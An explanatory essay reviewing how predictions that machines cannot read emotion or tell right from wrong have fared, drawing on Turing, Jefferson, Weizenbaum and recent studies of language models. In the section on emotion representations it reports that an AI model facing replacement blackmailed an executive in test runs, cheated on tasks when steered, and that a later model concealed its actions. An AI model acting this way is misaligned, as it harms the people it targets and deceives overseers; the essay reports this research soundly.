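# How past predictions about machines understanding emotion and ethics have fared

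## What was predicted, and how such a prediction can be tested

Since the first electronic computers appeared in the 1940s, scientists, philosophers and journalists have predicted which human abilities machines would come to share. Many of these predictions were that machines would never read emotion, work out what another person believes, or tell right from wrong. An argument that machines cannot do a certain thing is called an impossibility argument. It applies to every later machine as well as current ones, so one machine that does the thing refutes it. A report that machines do not do something yet, by contrast, may be true when written and out of date ten years later.

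These arguments are much older than large language models, but testing them became practical only with those models. Developers train the models to predict the next piece of text and then train them further to answer people usefully.

### Turing's list and his diagnosis

The best-known early collection of such predictions is in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950). Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator, exchanging typed messages, tries to tell a machine from a person. He then answered nine objections, one of which he called "Arguments from Various Disabilities". People who make these arguments accept that machines can do a good deal but claim that no machine will ever do X. Turing's examples of X included telling right from wrong, being kind or friendly, having a sense of humour,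 falling in love, learning from experience, and enjoying strawberries and cream.

Turing observed that people seldom gave support for such statements. He thought most came from induction. A person sees thousands of machines, each with one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and concludes that machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He attributed many of the limits people had noticed to the machines' small storage. Machines that could store even a thousand digits had been very rare until shortly before he wrote, but the Manchester computer of 1950 held about 165,000 binary digits.

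He also thought that many of the disabilities were "disguised forms of the argument from consciousness", the argument that a machine without feelings does not think, for which he quoted a 1949 lecture by Professor Jefferson. If someone explained how a machine could do X, listeners were unimpressed, because any method a machine used had to be mechanical and so seemed "rather base". Their objection was therefore not about what the machine could do.

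The two diagnoses lead to different tests. A new kind of machine can overturn a generalisation from old machines more easily than it can overturn a claim about consciousness, because that claim concerns something behind the machine's behaviour.

### Three readings of one claim

"A machine cannot understand X" can mean that the machine lacks performance, competence or felt emotion. Performance means giving outputs that meet the standard of a test. Competence means basing good outputs on the considerations that matter, so that they stay good when irrelevant details change. Felt emotion means experiencing an emotion, as distinct from recognising it, naming it or responding to it. The claim that a machine cannot tell right from wrong can likewise mean any of these three things.

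If the claim is about performance, it predicts low scores. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested a related ability, judging what behaviour is appropriate. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings (laughing at a job interview, reading in church) and had 555 Americans each rate some of the combinations from 0 to 9. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 then estimated the average rating for each combination. Its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were. Three later models beat between 96% and 99% of participants. The models still made some odd errors. For example, GPT-4.5 estimated 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, but the average rating was 7.72. Manners are only part of morality, but these results contradict a prediction of general failure.

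**Competence.** In a 2026 *Nature* paper described by UAB Reporter (2026), Haas and colleagues argue that good answers do not establish moral competence. A model may reproduce the surface of moral reasoning with nothing stable underneath. They call this the "facsimile problem", which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses. One tests for competence by changing the details of a case and seeing which changes affect the model's answer. For example, a competent model should judge lying to one's spouse more acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party, but the day of the week should make no difference.

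Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this type in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They showed five models pairs of short stories, each story violating a different moral principle, and asked which violation was worse. Anyone who weighs the principles should give transitive answers: if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. In 36 of 60 sets of choices, the answers fitted a single ranking, at least weakly. When the researchers presented the same pairs in reverse order, the ranking, or the pattern of its failures, changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest model, with no change in three of its six comparisons. Pooling the answers from every set hid these inconsistencies and gave four of the five models a clear ranking close to the usual human one.

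In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short irrelevant passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. Unpleasant passages made one small model over 30% less likely to choose the right action in clear-cut cases. GPT-4.1's choices showed no detectable change in most comparisons.

These results count against competence, with two qualifications. First, Wasson and colleagues read each choice from the first piece of text a model produced, before any reasoning, and models that reason first can reach different conclusions. Second, few people would be competent if competence required complete immunity to irrelevant details. The order and framing of options change human moral choices too, and Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower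 noise made them less so.

**Feeling.** The remaining reading is that a machine cannot tell right from wrong because nothing matters to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts a version of this, that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Test scores have little bearing on this reading, and evidence from inside the models is hard to interpret. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they artificially strengthened the "blissful" representation while the model considered certain activities, its preference for those activities increased. Strengthening the "hostile" representation reduced it. They stress that none of this implies the model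 has subjective experience.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, built a statistical model that combines a person's confidence in rival theories of consciousness with that person's reading of the evidence. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ran from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. The researchers warn that this spread shows how much the assumptions matter and is not a measured range. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) treats the question as a machine version of the problem of other minds, the difficulty of knowing that anyone else has experiences. Turing made a similar point in his reply to Jefferson, writing that people cannot verify each other's thoughts either and get by on a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

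### Hand-programmed systems and language models

Most claims made before about 2020 concerned a different kind of program. As Turing described programming in his day, a programmer who wanted a machine to imitate a person at a complex task would ask how the person did it and translate the answer into a table of instructions. Someone therefore had to be able to state every step.

MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, is an example of this approach. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, it used the duties of respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. A professional ethicist went through cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she entered a number for each duty, and she marked the response she thought right. The program then looked for a procedure that reproduced all her judgements. It learned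 in a sense, but a person had supplied both the duties and the numbers. The program also needed one definite answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

Developers first train a language model only to predict what comes next in a very large body of human writing. Sofroniew and colleagues explain that this would teach a model something about emotion because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a model that represents the difference predicts better. Developers then train the model to play the part of a helpful assistant. Their guidance cannot cover every situation, and where it doesn't, the model relies on what it learned from the text. Turing foresaw something like this when he suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside.

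The change surprised people in the field. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, recalls that until around mid-2022 the idea of an AI system with any moral competence was "fanciful". He had thought the technical field of machine ethics, with its proposals to translate Kant's categorical imperative into a programming language, was mostly a waste of time. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, write that researchers had expected to need to program a moral theory, have machines learn values from people's choices, or find some equivalent of human moral learning. Training on internet text, followed by training on instructions and human feedback, turned out to be enough for at least some moral reasoning.

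Turing himself agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality. An older argument from that premise can be sound about instruction tables and still make a false prediction about machines. An argument that machines lack bodies or feelings does not depend on how anyone programs them, so language models do not affect its premise.

### What a fair test needs

A test needs a human baseline, meaning the score of a described group of people on the same test. Giving people and models the same test is difficult. In the study by Strimling and colleagues, the models estimated an average rating, while the people gave their own ratings. The researchers defend the comparison by arguing that a person's rating of appropriateness is already an estimate of a shared norm. That is reasonable, but the instructions still favored the models.

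The mismatch can also put the models at a disadvantage. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios, each with an expert-written rubric listing the points a good answer should contain. Zhu and Lazar objected that the experts had written lists while the models had written free-form answers. When they asked three leading models to write rubrics, their rubrics covered 84–89% of the experts' points, compared with 68–72% for the same models' free-form answers. But four much smaller models also reached 81–86%, which suggests that listing many considerations is fairly easy and does not separate strong moral reasoners from weak ones.

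Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training text. It is a serious problem for tests of ethics because researchers have used the same stories for decades. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at .95 with human ratings. All the scenarios came from earlier psychological research, so the correlation may partly reflect memorization. Haas and colleagues therefore call for questions no model has seen, and for several wordings and formats of each question. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested models first on published stories and then on new ones.

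Researchers also need to set the standard before they see the results. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that benchmarks define moral competence differently and so lead to different conclusions about the same technology. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the human-written rubrics in MoReBench broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. They had a good reason for the change, since the rule already existed, but a test should avoid revisions that large after the scores are in. Sceptics can also change the standard, by calling an ability essential and then dismissing it as trivial once a machine has it.

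### Classifying a prediction

Many older claims came with no test, so somebody has to work out what they predicted. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) offers a method. It defines a prediction as any statement about future AI that evidence could show to be false, and it sorts predictions into four types.

| Type | What it asserts | Example |
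|---|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | A milestone will arrive by a date | A machine will pass Turing's test by 2000 |
| Scenarios | If certain conditions hold, a result will follow | Cheap, easily copied human-level AI will cause mass unemployment |
| Plans | A particular plan, if someone carries it out, will succeed | Scanning a brain and simulating the scan will produce AI |
| Issues and metastatements | An approach faces an obstacle, or the whole field has some property | AI needs a new understanding of epistemology |

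Impossibility arguments belong in the last row. Armstrong and colleagues also ask what supports a prediction: a causal model, an extrapolated trend, an "outside view" that groups similar cases and projects their common pattern, a philosophical argument, or the judgement of experts or non-experts. Turing's opponents mostly took an outside view of machines without saying so.

The next step is to extract a claim that evidence could refute. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that a formal system can express but cannot prove. This sets no limit on what a machine could do in practice, so Armstrong and colleagues draw from it the weaker prediction that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. They also look for hidden assumptions, such as Lucas's assumption that a real computer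 program behaves like an ideal logical system that instantly knows everything it can prove, which no program does. They caution against using the method to overstate arguments one dislikes or understate those one favours.

The prediction that "no machine will tell right from wrong" can be made testable in the same way. One testable version is that no program will match people's verdicts on moral cases that are new to it. Many statements of the prediction are based on the assumption that a program can only follow rules somebody has written down.

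### Why failed predictions make a poor sample

A collection of failed predictions is not a fair sample of all predictions. A better sample exists for timelines. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute searched the online literature exhaustively and assembled 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, which Armstrong and colleagues then analysed. By contrast, people quote the famous statements about what machines will never do because those statements turned out badly. The word "never" adds a further bias, since a machine can refute such a claim at any time but the claim can never be confirmed. Nearly all the claims that events have settled will therefore be failures, however good the rest may be.

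People who collect failed predictions also tend to turn cautious remarks into claims of impossibility. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything", and later readers took this as a limit on all machines. Turing read it as a fair comment on the evidence she had. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher James Moor, who treated how much ethics a machine could learn as an open question for experiment, so his position cannot be counted as a failed prediction.

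Optimistic predictions fail too, and the verdict on a prediction can depend on when it is judged. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, argued in 1965 that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of human language. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues warned against hindsight and found that anyone judging fairly at the time would have trusted the organisers. They nonetheless called Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient", though they faulted him for pushing them to extremes. By 2022, computers were handling ambiguous language well enough to hold a conversation.

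## Whether a machine without feelings can read emotion

Sir Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon, made the best-known early argument about machines and emotion in his lecture "The Mind of Mechanical Man". He gave it on 9 June 1949, according to History of Information's *Neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson Discusses the Differences between Computers and the Human Brain*. The *British Medical Journal* printed the lecture the same year, and History of Medicine's *The mind of mechanical man* describes it as the inspiration for Turing's 1950 paper.

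### Jefferson's lecture and Turing's oral examination

Jefferson would agree that a machine equals a brain only if it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. In the passage Turing quoted, Jefferson said that no machine could "feel (and not merely artificially signal, an easy contrivance)" satisfaction when it succeeded or grief when a valve blew. He therefore accepted that a machine could easily give signs of emotion, but denied that it would feel any.

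*The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the rough notes of a philosophy seminar that Turing and Jefferson attended in Manchester in October 1949, records a similar objection from the philosopher Dorothy Emmet, who said the vital difference seemed to be that a machine is not conscious. Turing answered that when he did a sum on a blackboard, the method he consciously followed was different from the unconscious working of his nervous system.

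In his published reply to Jefferson, Turing used the example of an oral examination, which examiners hold to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, a machine has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's cheerful hero, would surely not mind the comparison. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep up answers like these.

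This examination tests something narrower than what Jefferson had denied. To pass it, a machine has to know how people feel about winter, Christmas and compliments, but it need not feel anything itself. Turing set this difference aside by pointing out that people cannot verify each other's thoughts either. He accepted that consciousness was mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve that mystery before answering whether machines can think.

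### The missing premise

Jefferson's argument makes no prediction about whether machines can recognise emotion. A sceptic who wants one has to add a second premise:

1. No machine feels emotion.
2. Only something that feels emotion can recognise it in others.
3. Therefore no machine can recognise emotion in others.

The second premise has some appeal, because people often work out how a friend feels by imagining themselves in the friend's position. Turing conceded something similar when he said that a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream, though unimportant in itself, would make some kinds of friendliness between people and machines harder. But emotions follow situations in fairly regular ways, and a machine may be able to learn these patterns from descriptions instead.

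The conclusion can be tested. If it is false, at least one of the premises is false, although the test cannot show which. Someone who is still sure that machines feel nothing must then reject the second premise.

### What emotional intelligence tests ask

Psychologists use the term "ability emotional intelligence" for skill at recognising, understanding and managing emotions, and they measure it with tests that have right and wrong answers. Most items briefly describe a situation. In one invented example, Tomas has waited two weeks for the result of a biopsy, and the doctor calls to say the lump is harmless. Is Tomas most likely to feel pride, relief, envy, hope or regret? The correct answer is relief, which people feel when something they feared does not happen. Other items ask what the person should do next.

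In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five emotional intelligence tests to six models: DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365, Gemini 1.5 Flash, ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-o1. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations, in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the human samples. All six models scored more than one standard deviation above the human mean, and ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 scored more than two above it.

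| Test | What it asks | Six models | Original human sample | Later participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The most effective action for someone in an unpleasant situation | 78% | 52% | 69% (short form) |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Which emotion a situation will cause, or what caused an emotion | 78% | 60% | 63% (short form) |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | Which two emotions a longer story describes | 85% | 67% | 68% |
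| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Regulation | Which thoughts help with one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Management | How to respond to another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% | 54% |
| Average | | 81% | 56% | 62% |

The human baseline is the weakest part of the comparison. The researchers took the 56% from the studies in which the tests' developers first tried them out, rather than testing people alongside the models. Those studies used Australian undergraduates for two tests, online workers for another, and students and university staff for the remaining two. The last column of the table comes from the second part of the same project, in which British and American adults took the original tests. The gap is 19 points with these later participants, instead of 25. On the first test it falls from 26 points to 9, although the later participants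 took a short form of that test, which may have been easier.

Comparing models with the human average also leaves out the people who do well. On the test with longer stories, the models' 85% was one standard deviation above the original human mean. If human scores followed a normal distribution, about one person in six would score at least that high.

Another difficulty is that nobody can ask Tomas how he felt, so test developers rely on experts or psychological theory for the right answers. A language model was probably trained on much of that theory, which may help it choose the textbook answer. It may also have been trained on the questions, since the developers of the first two tests published their full item lists online. Exposure to the questions probably does not fully explain the scores, however, because the models scored highest on the Regulation test, whose items are under copyright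 and could be printed by the researchers only in summary.

### When ChatGPT-4 wrote the tests

The second part of the project avoids some of these problems, because writing a new question requires more than remembering an old one. Schlegel and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 the correct answers to the items it had missed and asked it to write new items of the same kind, with an answer key. It produced 105 scenarios. To check for copying, they had 434 people rate how similar each new scenario was to each original. For 88% of the new scenarios, every original had an average similarity rating below 5 out of 7.

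Another 467 people then took an original test and its new counterpart, without knowing that a model had written one of them. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions, a difference within the margin the researchers had set in advance for equivalence. But the averages are close partly because large differences on individual tests cancel out. On the first test in the table, participants scored 69% on the original and 93% on ChatGPT-4's version, which contained many very easy items. On the test with longer stories, they scored 68% on the original and 47% on the new version, where very few people chose the answer marked correct on some items. This can mean that an item is hard or that the wrong answer was marked correct.

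*Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the researchers' summary for a general audience on Springer Nature Communities, describes the two sets of tests as similar in difficulty, reliability and validity, but the paper itself confirms statistical equivalence only for difficulty. Participants also found the new scenarios slightly less varied. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT-4 can draft a test but that people still have to pilot it.

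Even with the higher human baseline, these results contradict the prediction that machines cannot recognise emotion, at least when the evidence is in writing. The researchers say the models show cognitive empathy, meaning that they understand what others feel, and leave open whether a machine could share the feeling. (Whether people find a machine's replies comforting is a further question.)

### Voice, video and live conversation

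A written scenario puts everything the reader needs into words. Turing had the players in his game type their answers so that tone of voice could not help the interrogator, and most emotional intelligence tests for language models also leave out tone. In results from 2025 and 2026, systems did much worse when they had to use tone.

*AHELM* (2025) compared models that accept audio with simple systems that transcribed the speech and passed the text to a language model. The transcript systems ranked second to fourth at detecting emotion, even though they never received the speaker's tone. On one set of dialogues, the best of them scored 57%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, scored 47%. Much of the apparent skill at hearing emotion therefore came from understanding the words. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on sarcasm, where the tone often contradicts the words, scoring about 66% against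 56–58% for the transcript systems.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) separates the two kinds of evidence more directly. The researchers gave models sentences whose wording was neutral, matched the speaker's emotion or conflicted with it, and presented them as text, audio or both. The models relied more on the words than on the sound. When only the sound could reveal the emotion, they scored 25–35%.

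A system may also detect a cue without acting on it. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) compared what voice systems did after hearing a call with what they did after reading its transcript. Eleven of 23 systems passed this test, meaning that they changed their actions in response to the audio more than a words-only system did. Only one of the seven commercial agents for live conversation passed. The successes came almost entirely from cases where the instructions stated how to respond to the cue. When asked to identify the cue, five systems did so at least half the time but had failed the action test, while three that had passed it identified the cue less than half the time. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), which uses human ratings of systems that converse in speech, similarly warns that a good score for understanding emotion does not show that the audio added anything to the transcript.

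Models also have difficulty reading emotion in video. *MME-Emotion* (2025) contains over 6,000 clips with questions about the emotions in them, and the best of the 20 models tested reached a recognition score of 39.3%. We would need human scores on the same clips to know how far the models were behind people.

These failures give little support to the second premise. If a lack of feelings caused the errors, the models should make them with written scenarios too, since they have no more feelings when they read than when they listen. A more likely cause is that the models had learned less about sound and moving images than about text.

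Evidence about other cultures is thinner. Schlegel and colleagues used tests from Australia and Switzerland, and they point out that the best way to show or manage an emotion differs between societies. A model that gives the answer scored as correct to a question about a crying colleague may therefore give bad advice elsewhere. Sofroniew and colleagues cite slightly more encouraging evidence from a study in which emotion-related features inside language models predicted how people rated the emotional tone of words in several languages. But knowing what a word suggests is only part of knowing how people in a place behave.

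### How language models represent emotion

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model reaches its answers, which a test score does not show, by examining the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports internal structures that resemble appraisals. Appraisals are the judgements that lead to an emotion, such as whether someone else caused a situation or whether one can control it. This supports the idea that a model can infer an emotion from a description of the circumstances without having to feel it.

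Sofroniew and colleagues found their 171 emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by having the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion, without naming the emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity on the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave each emotion a vector, a direction in the space of the model's internal activity, and the researchers could measure how strongly any other text activated it.

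In one check, a user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose. The "terrified" vector was more active at a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, although the user sounded happy both times. The vector evidently responded to what the message meant and not just to emotional words.

The vectors are also arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. One main dimension runs from unpleasant to pleasant and another from calm to intense. For the 45 emotions that people had also rated in a study, the vectors' positions on these dimensions correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity.

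In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated this part of the work on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. Pleasantness appeared again, with a correlation of 0.72. Intensity reached 0.67, but only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated. Much of the arrangement was already present in the fixed codes that the model assigns to pieces of words before it considers context. Human writing evidently contains much information about how emotions relate to each other, and a model can pick this up from the vocabulary alone. This helps to explain how a machine could recognise emotion without feeling it.

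### What the representations show about feeling

Several of Sofroniew and colleagues' findings make it hard to treat the vectors as the model's own feelings. The same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters. They track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no emotional state that lasted through a conversation. The model represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, but it does this for any two characters and has no representation reserved for itself.

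The vectors nevertheless affect behaviour. In one test, an early version of the model played a company's email assistant and learned that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector and suppressed the "calm" one, the rate rose to 72%, and when they did the opposite, it fell to zero.

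The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that this falls short of emotion. In their account, an emotion interprets a situation and then reorganises how the whole system responds to it, which does not require a body or conscious feeling. A frightened person's attention narrows, their decisions speed up, and these changes last until the threat has passed. They find some evidence of the interpretation in Claude but not of the reorganisation. They add that brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, so a consistent "fear" vector looks to them more like knowledge of what fear means. They would change their minds if researchers showed that such representations cause sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the kind of response.

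Another possibility is that the vectors track situations which people happen to describe in emotional terms, rather than emotions in particular, as Peiris (2026) suggests in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. On this reading, "desperate" marks the situation of someone who is running out of options. Strengthening "desperate" made Claude cheat more often on its tasks while its writing stayed composed. This supports Peiris's reading but does not settle the question, since desperate people can also cheat calmly. Peiris proposes a better test, measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, concealed what it had done. Anthropic's published analysis of those episodes used other tools. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while signs of concealment were strong, they would be missing something that matters for the model's behaviour.

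These disagreements concern the first premise, that no machine feels emotion, and do not change the test results. Someone who counts a representation of this kind as an emotion could even keep the second premise and say that language models recognise emotions because they have them. Jefferson would not have accepted this, because he meant felt emotion, which none of the experiments measures.

### Whether faces reveal emotion

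A narrower sceptical claim does not depend on whether machines have feelings. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than a thousand studies and concluded that nobody can reliably infer a person's emotion from facial movements alone. This limit applies to human observers as much as to software, and a better program will not overcome it if the face does not contain the information.

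Their review examined how reliably people make a particular face when they feel an emotion, how often they make that face for other reasons, and whether the pattern holds across cultures. Adults scowled in only about 30% of cases of anger, and people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. A program that labelled every scowl as anger would therefore miss most angry people and misjudge many who were only concentrating. The reviewers also found that a common kind of experiment exaggerates how much people agree on which emotion a face shows, because it uses posed faces and asks people to choose from a short list of emotion words.

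The claim has held up fairly well. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Durán and Fernández-Dols found that people who felt one of six basic emotions usually did not show the full expression the traditional theory predicts. The best evidence on the other side came the same year, when Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to label 16 facial expressions in about six million online videos. Each expression tended to occur in similar contexts, such as weddings or sports, in 12 regions of the world. This shows that faces carry some information, but the researchers measured each video's context, not what the people in it felt.

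Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2018 article for the view that automatic emotion recognition from video, audio and text is as accurate as human recognition. This is consistent with the review, because a program can agree with human observers about a face while both are wrong about what the person feels. Context helps both the program and the observers, and written scenarios supply a lot of it.

European Union law reflects similar doubts. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability among the shortcomings of such systems, which correspond to the criteria Barrett and colleagues used. It also mentions the imbalance of power between employers and staff and between schools and students.

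The ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it does not cover the analysis of written text. An employer therefore may not use a camera to judge whether staff are unhappy in a meeting, but the ban does not stop the employer from using a language model to estimate their mood from their emails. Data-protection law still applies to that use.

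## Whether comfort from a machine can count as empathy

A machine can name an emotion correctly without caring about the person who feels it. Several critics of AI have argued that empathy requires someone who cares, and that a sympathetic reply from a machine only imitates empathy.

Researchers commonly divide empathy into three parts: cognitive empathy, which is the understanding of emotion that emotional intelligence tests measure; emotional empathy, which is sharing another person's feeling; and motivational empathy, which is being moved to help. A person can have one part without the others. For example, *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) notes that people with psychopathy can be very good at recognising emotions they do not share.

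### Weizenbaum and the computer therapist

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied psychotherapists who encourage clients to do most of the talking. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords and usually turned it into a question. If someone wrote about "everybody", for example, ELIZA could ask who in particular they were thinking of. The article *The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum as being surprised at how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program.

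He was more concerned that some psychiatrists suggested using such programs with patients. In a passage quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he asked how therapists who no longer saw themselves as "an engaged human being acting as a healer" would see their patients.

Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, is mainly about what computers ought not to do. He accepted that they "can make psychiatric judgments" and might sometimes make correct ones, but thought they would do so on grounds no human being should accept. He made the same distinction in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his reply to a hostile review by a leading AI researcher. He saw no way to set a limit on a computer's intelligence, and he thought it wrong to argue that something is impossible for computers just because people do not yet know how to do it.

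McCarthy saw no good objection to machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm came with the cure. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to regard themselves as mere objects, and that this view of human beings would do too much damage to human culture.

The computer scientist Bruce Buchanan set out the argument in steps in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976):

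1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot describe every aspect of human experience.
3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of, and empathy for, human problems.

Only the second step is about what machines can do, and it does not imply that their replies will be poor. Buchanan found the moral step hard to apply because people sometimes want others to treat them as anonymous, as when they vote. Weizenbaum came closest to a prediction when he wrote that he could not see how machine therapy could cure anyone. But he meant "cure" in a broad sense, so an improvement in symptoms would not have proved him wrong.

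### Attention, effort and care

Montemayor and colleagues argued more directly that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both", though they limited the claim to medical and nursing care. In their account, an empathic doctor resonates with the patient, and this guides her attention as she imagines the patient's situation from the inside. She does not infer what the patient feels by comparing the patient's expression with feelings of her own. They argue that AI can only make inferences from representations and rules and has no intention to help, so any right response it gives is accidental.

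Their argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious. They say the doctor need not have any particular feeling, as long as her attention follows the patient's changing emotions and the patient notices. They describe three benefits: patients tell a doctor more of their medical history if she seems attuned to them, are more likely to follow treatment if she seems genuinely worried, and cope better with bad news.

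If the benefits of comfort depend on what the patient perceives, a machine might produce some of them without intending to help, and experiments could test whether it does. Montemayor and colleagues did not expect the same clinical benefits when patients know the comfort comes from AI, but they said researchers needed to test this.

The psychologist Anat Perry gave a different reason for doubt in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). She argued that people have limited time and energy, so someone who spends them on a friend's troubles shows that the friend matters. An AI system gives up nothing by replying, so in her view its reply cannot show that the recipient is uniquely important.

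These arguments suggest two predictions. If caring improves what people say, readers will find machine replies worse than human ones, even without knowing who wrote them. If people value comfort partly because somebody cared, they will value the same words less once they learn that a machine wrote them. Perry's argument supports only the second prediction.

### How people rate machine replies

In an early test in medicine, Ayers and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 195 questions from the public that verified physicians had answered on a Reddit forum. Health professionals who did not know which replies were which preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and judged them more empathetic. The chatbot's replies were also much longer, and the physicians may not have had time to write as much.

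Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared GPT-4 with stronger human competitors. They wrote ten short accounts of personal experiences, five happy and five unhappy, and collected replies from GPT-4 and from people. In two of their four studies, research staff ranked ten online writers and used replies from the best five. In the other two, the human replies came from five trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. In all, 556 participants rated the replies for compassion on a scale from 1 to 5.

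In the first study, participants did not know who had written the replies. GPT-4's replies received an average rating of 4.08, compared with 3.50 for the selected writers' replies. The difference was 0.73 standard deviations (d = 0.73), which falls between the conventional values for a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8). Participants who did not know the source rated GPT-4's replies 0.83 points higher than the crisis-line volunteers' replies and picked them as better 74% of the time.

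However, the volunteers had trained to help callers by telephone, and the study asked them to write. Raters found their replies no more compassionate than those of the selected online writers, so the volunteers may not have been showing their professional skill. The raters were also judging comfort meant for someone else.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked recipients instead. In the last of their four studies, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose a person or an AI to respond to each. About eight hours later, most of them received truthfully labeled replies to one or two of the situations from the sources they had chosen. They rated ChatGPT-4o's replies about a quarter of a point higher than human ones on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and making them feel heard.

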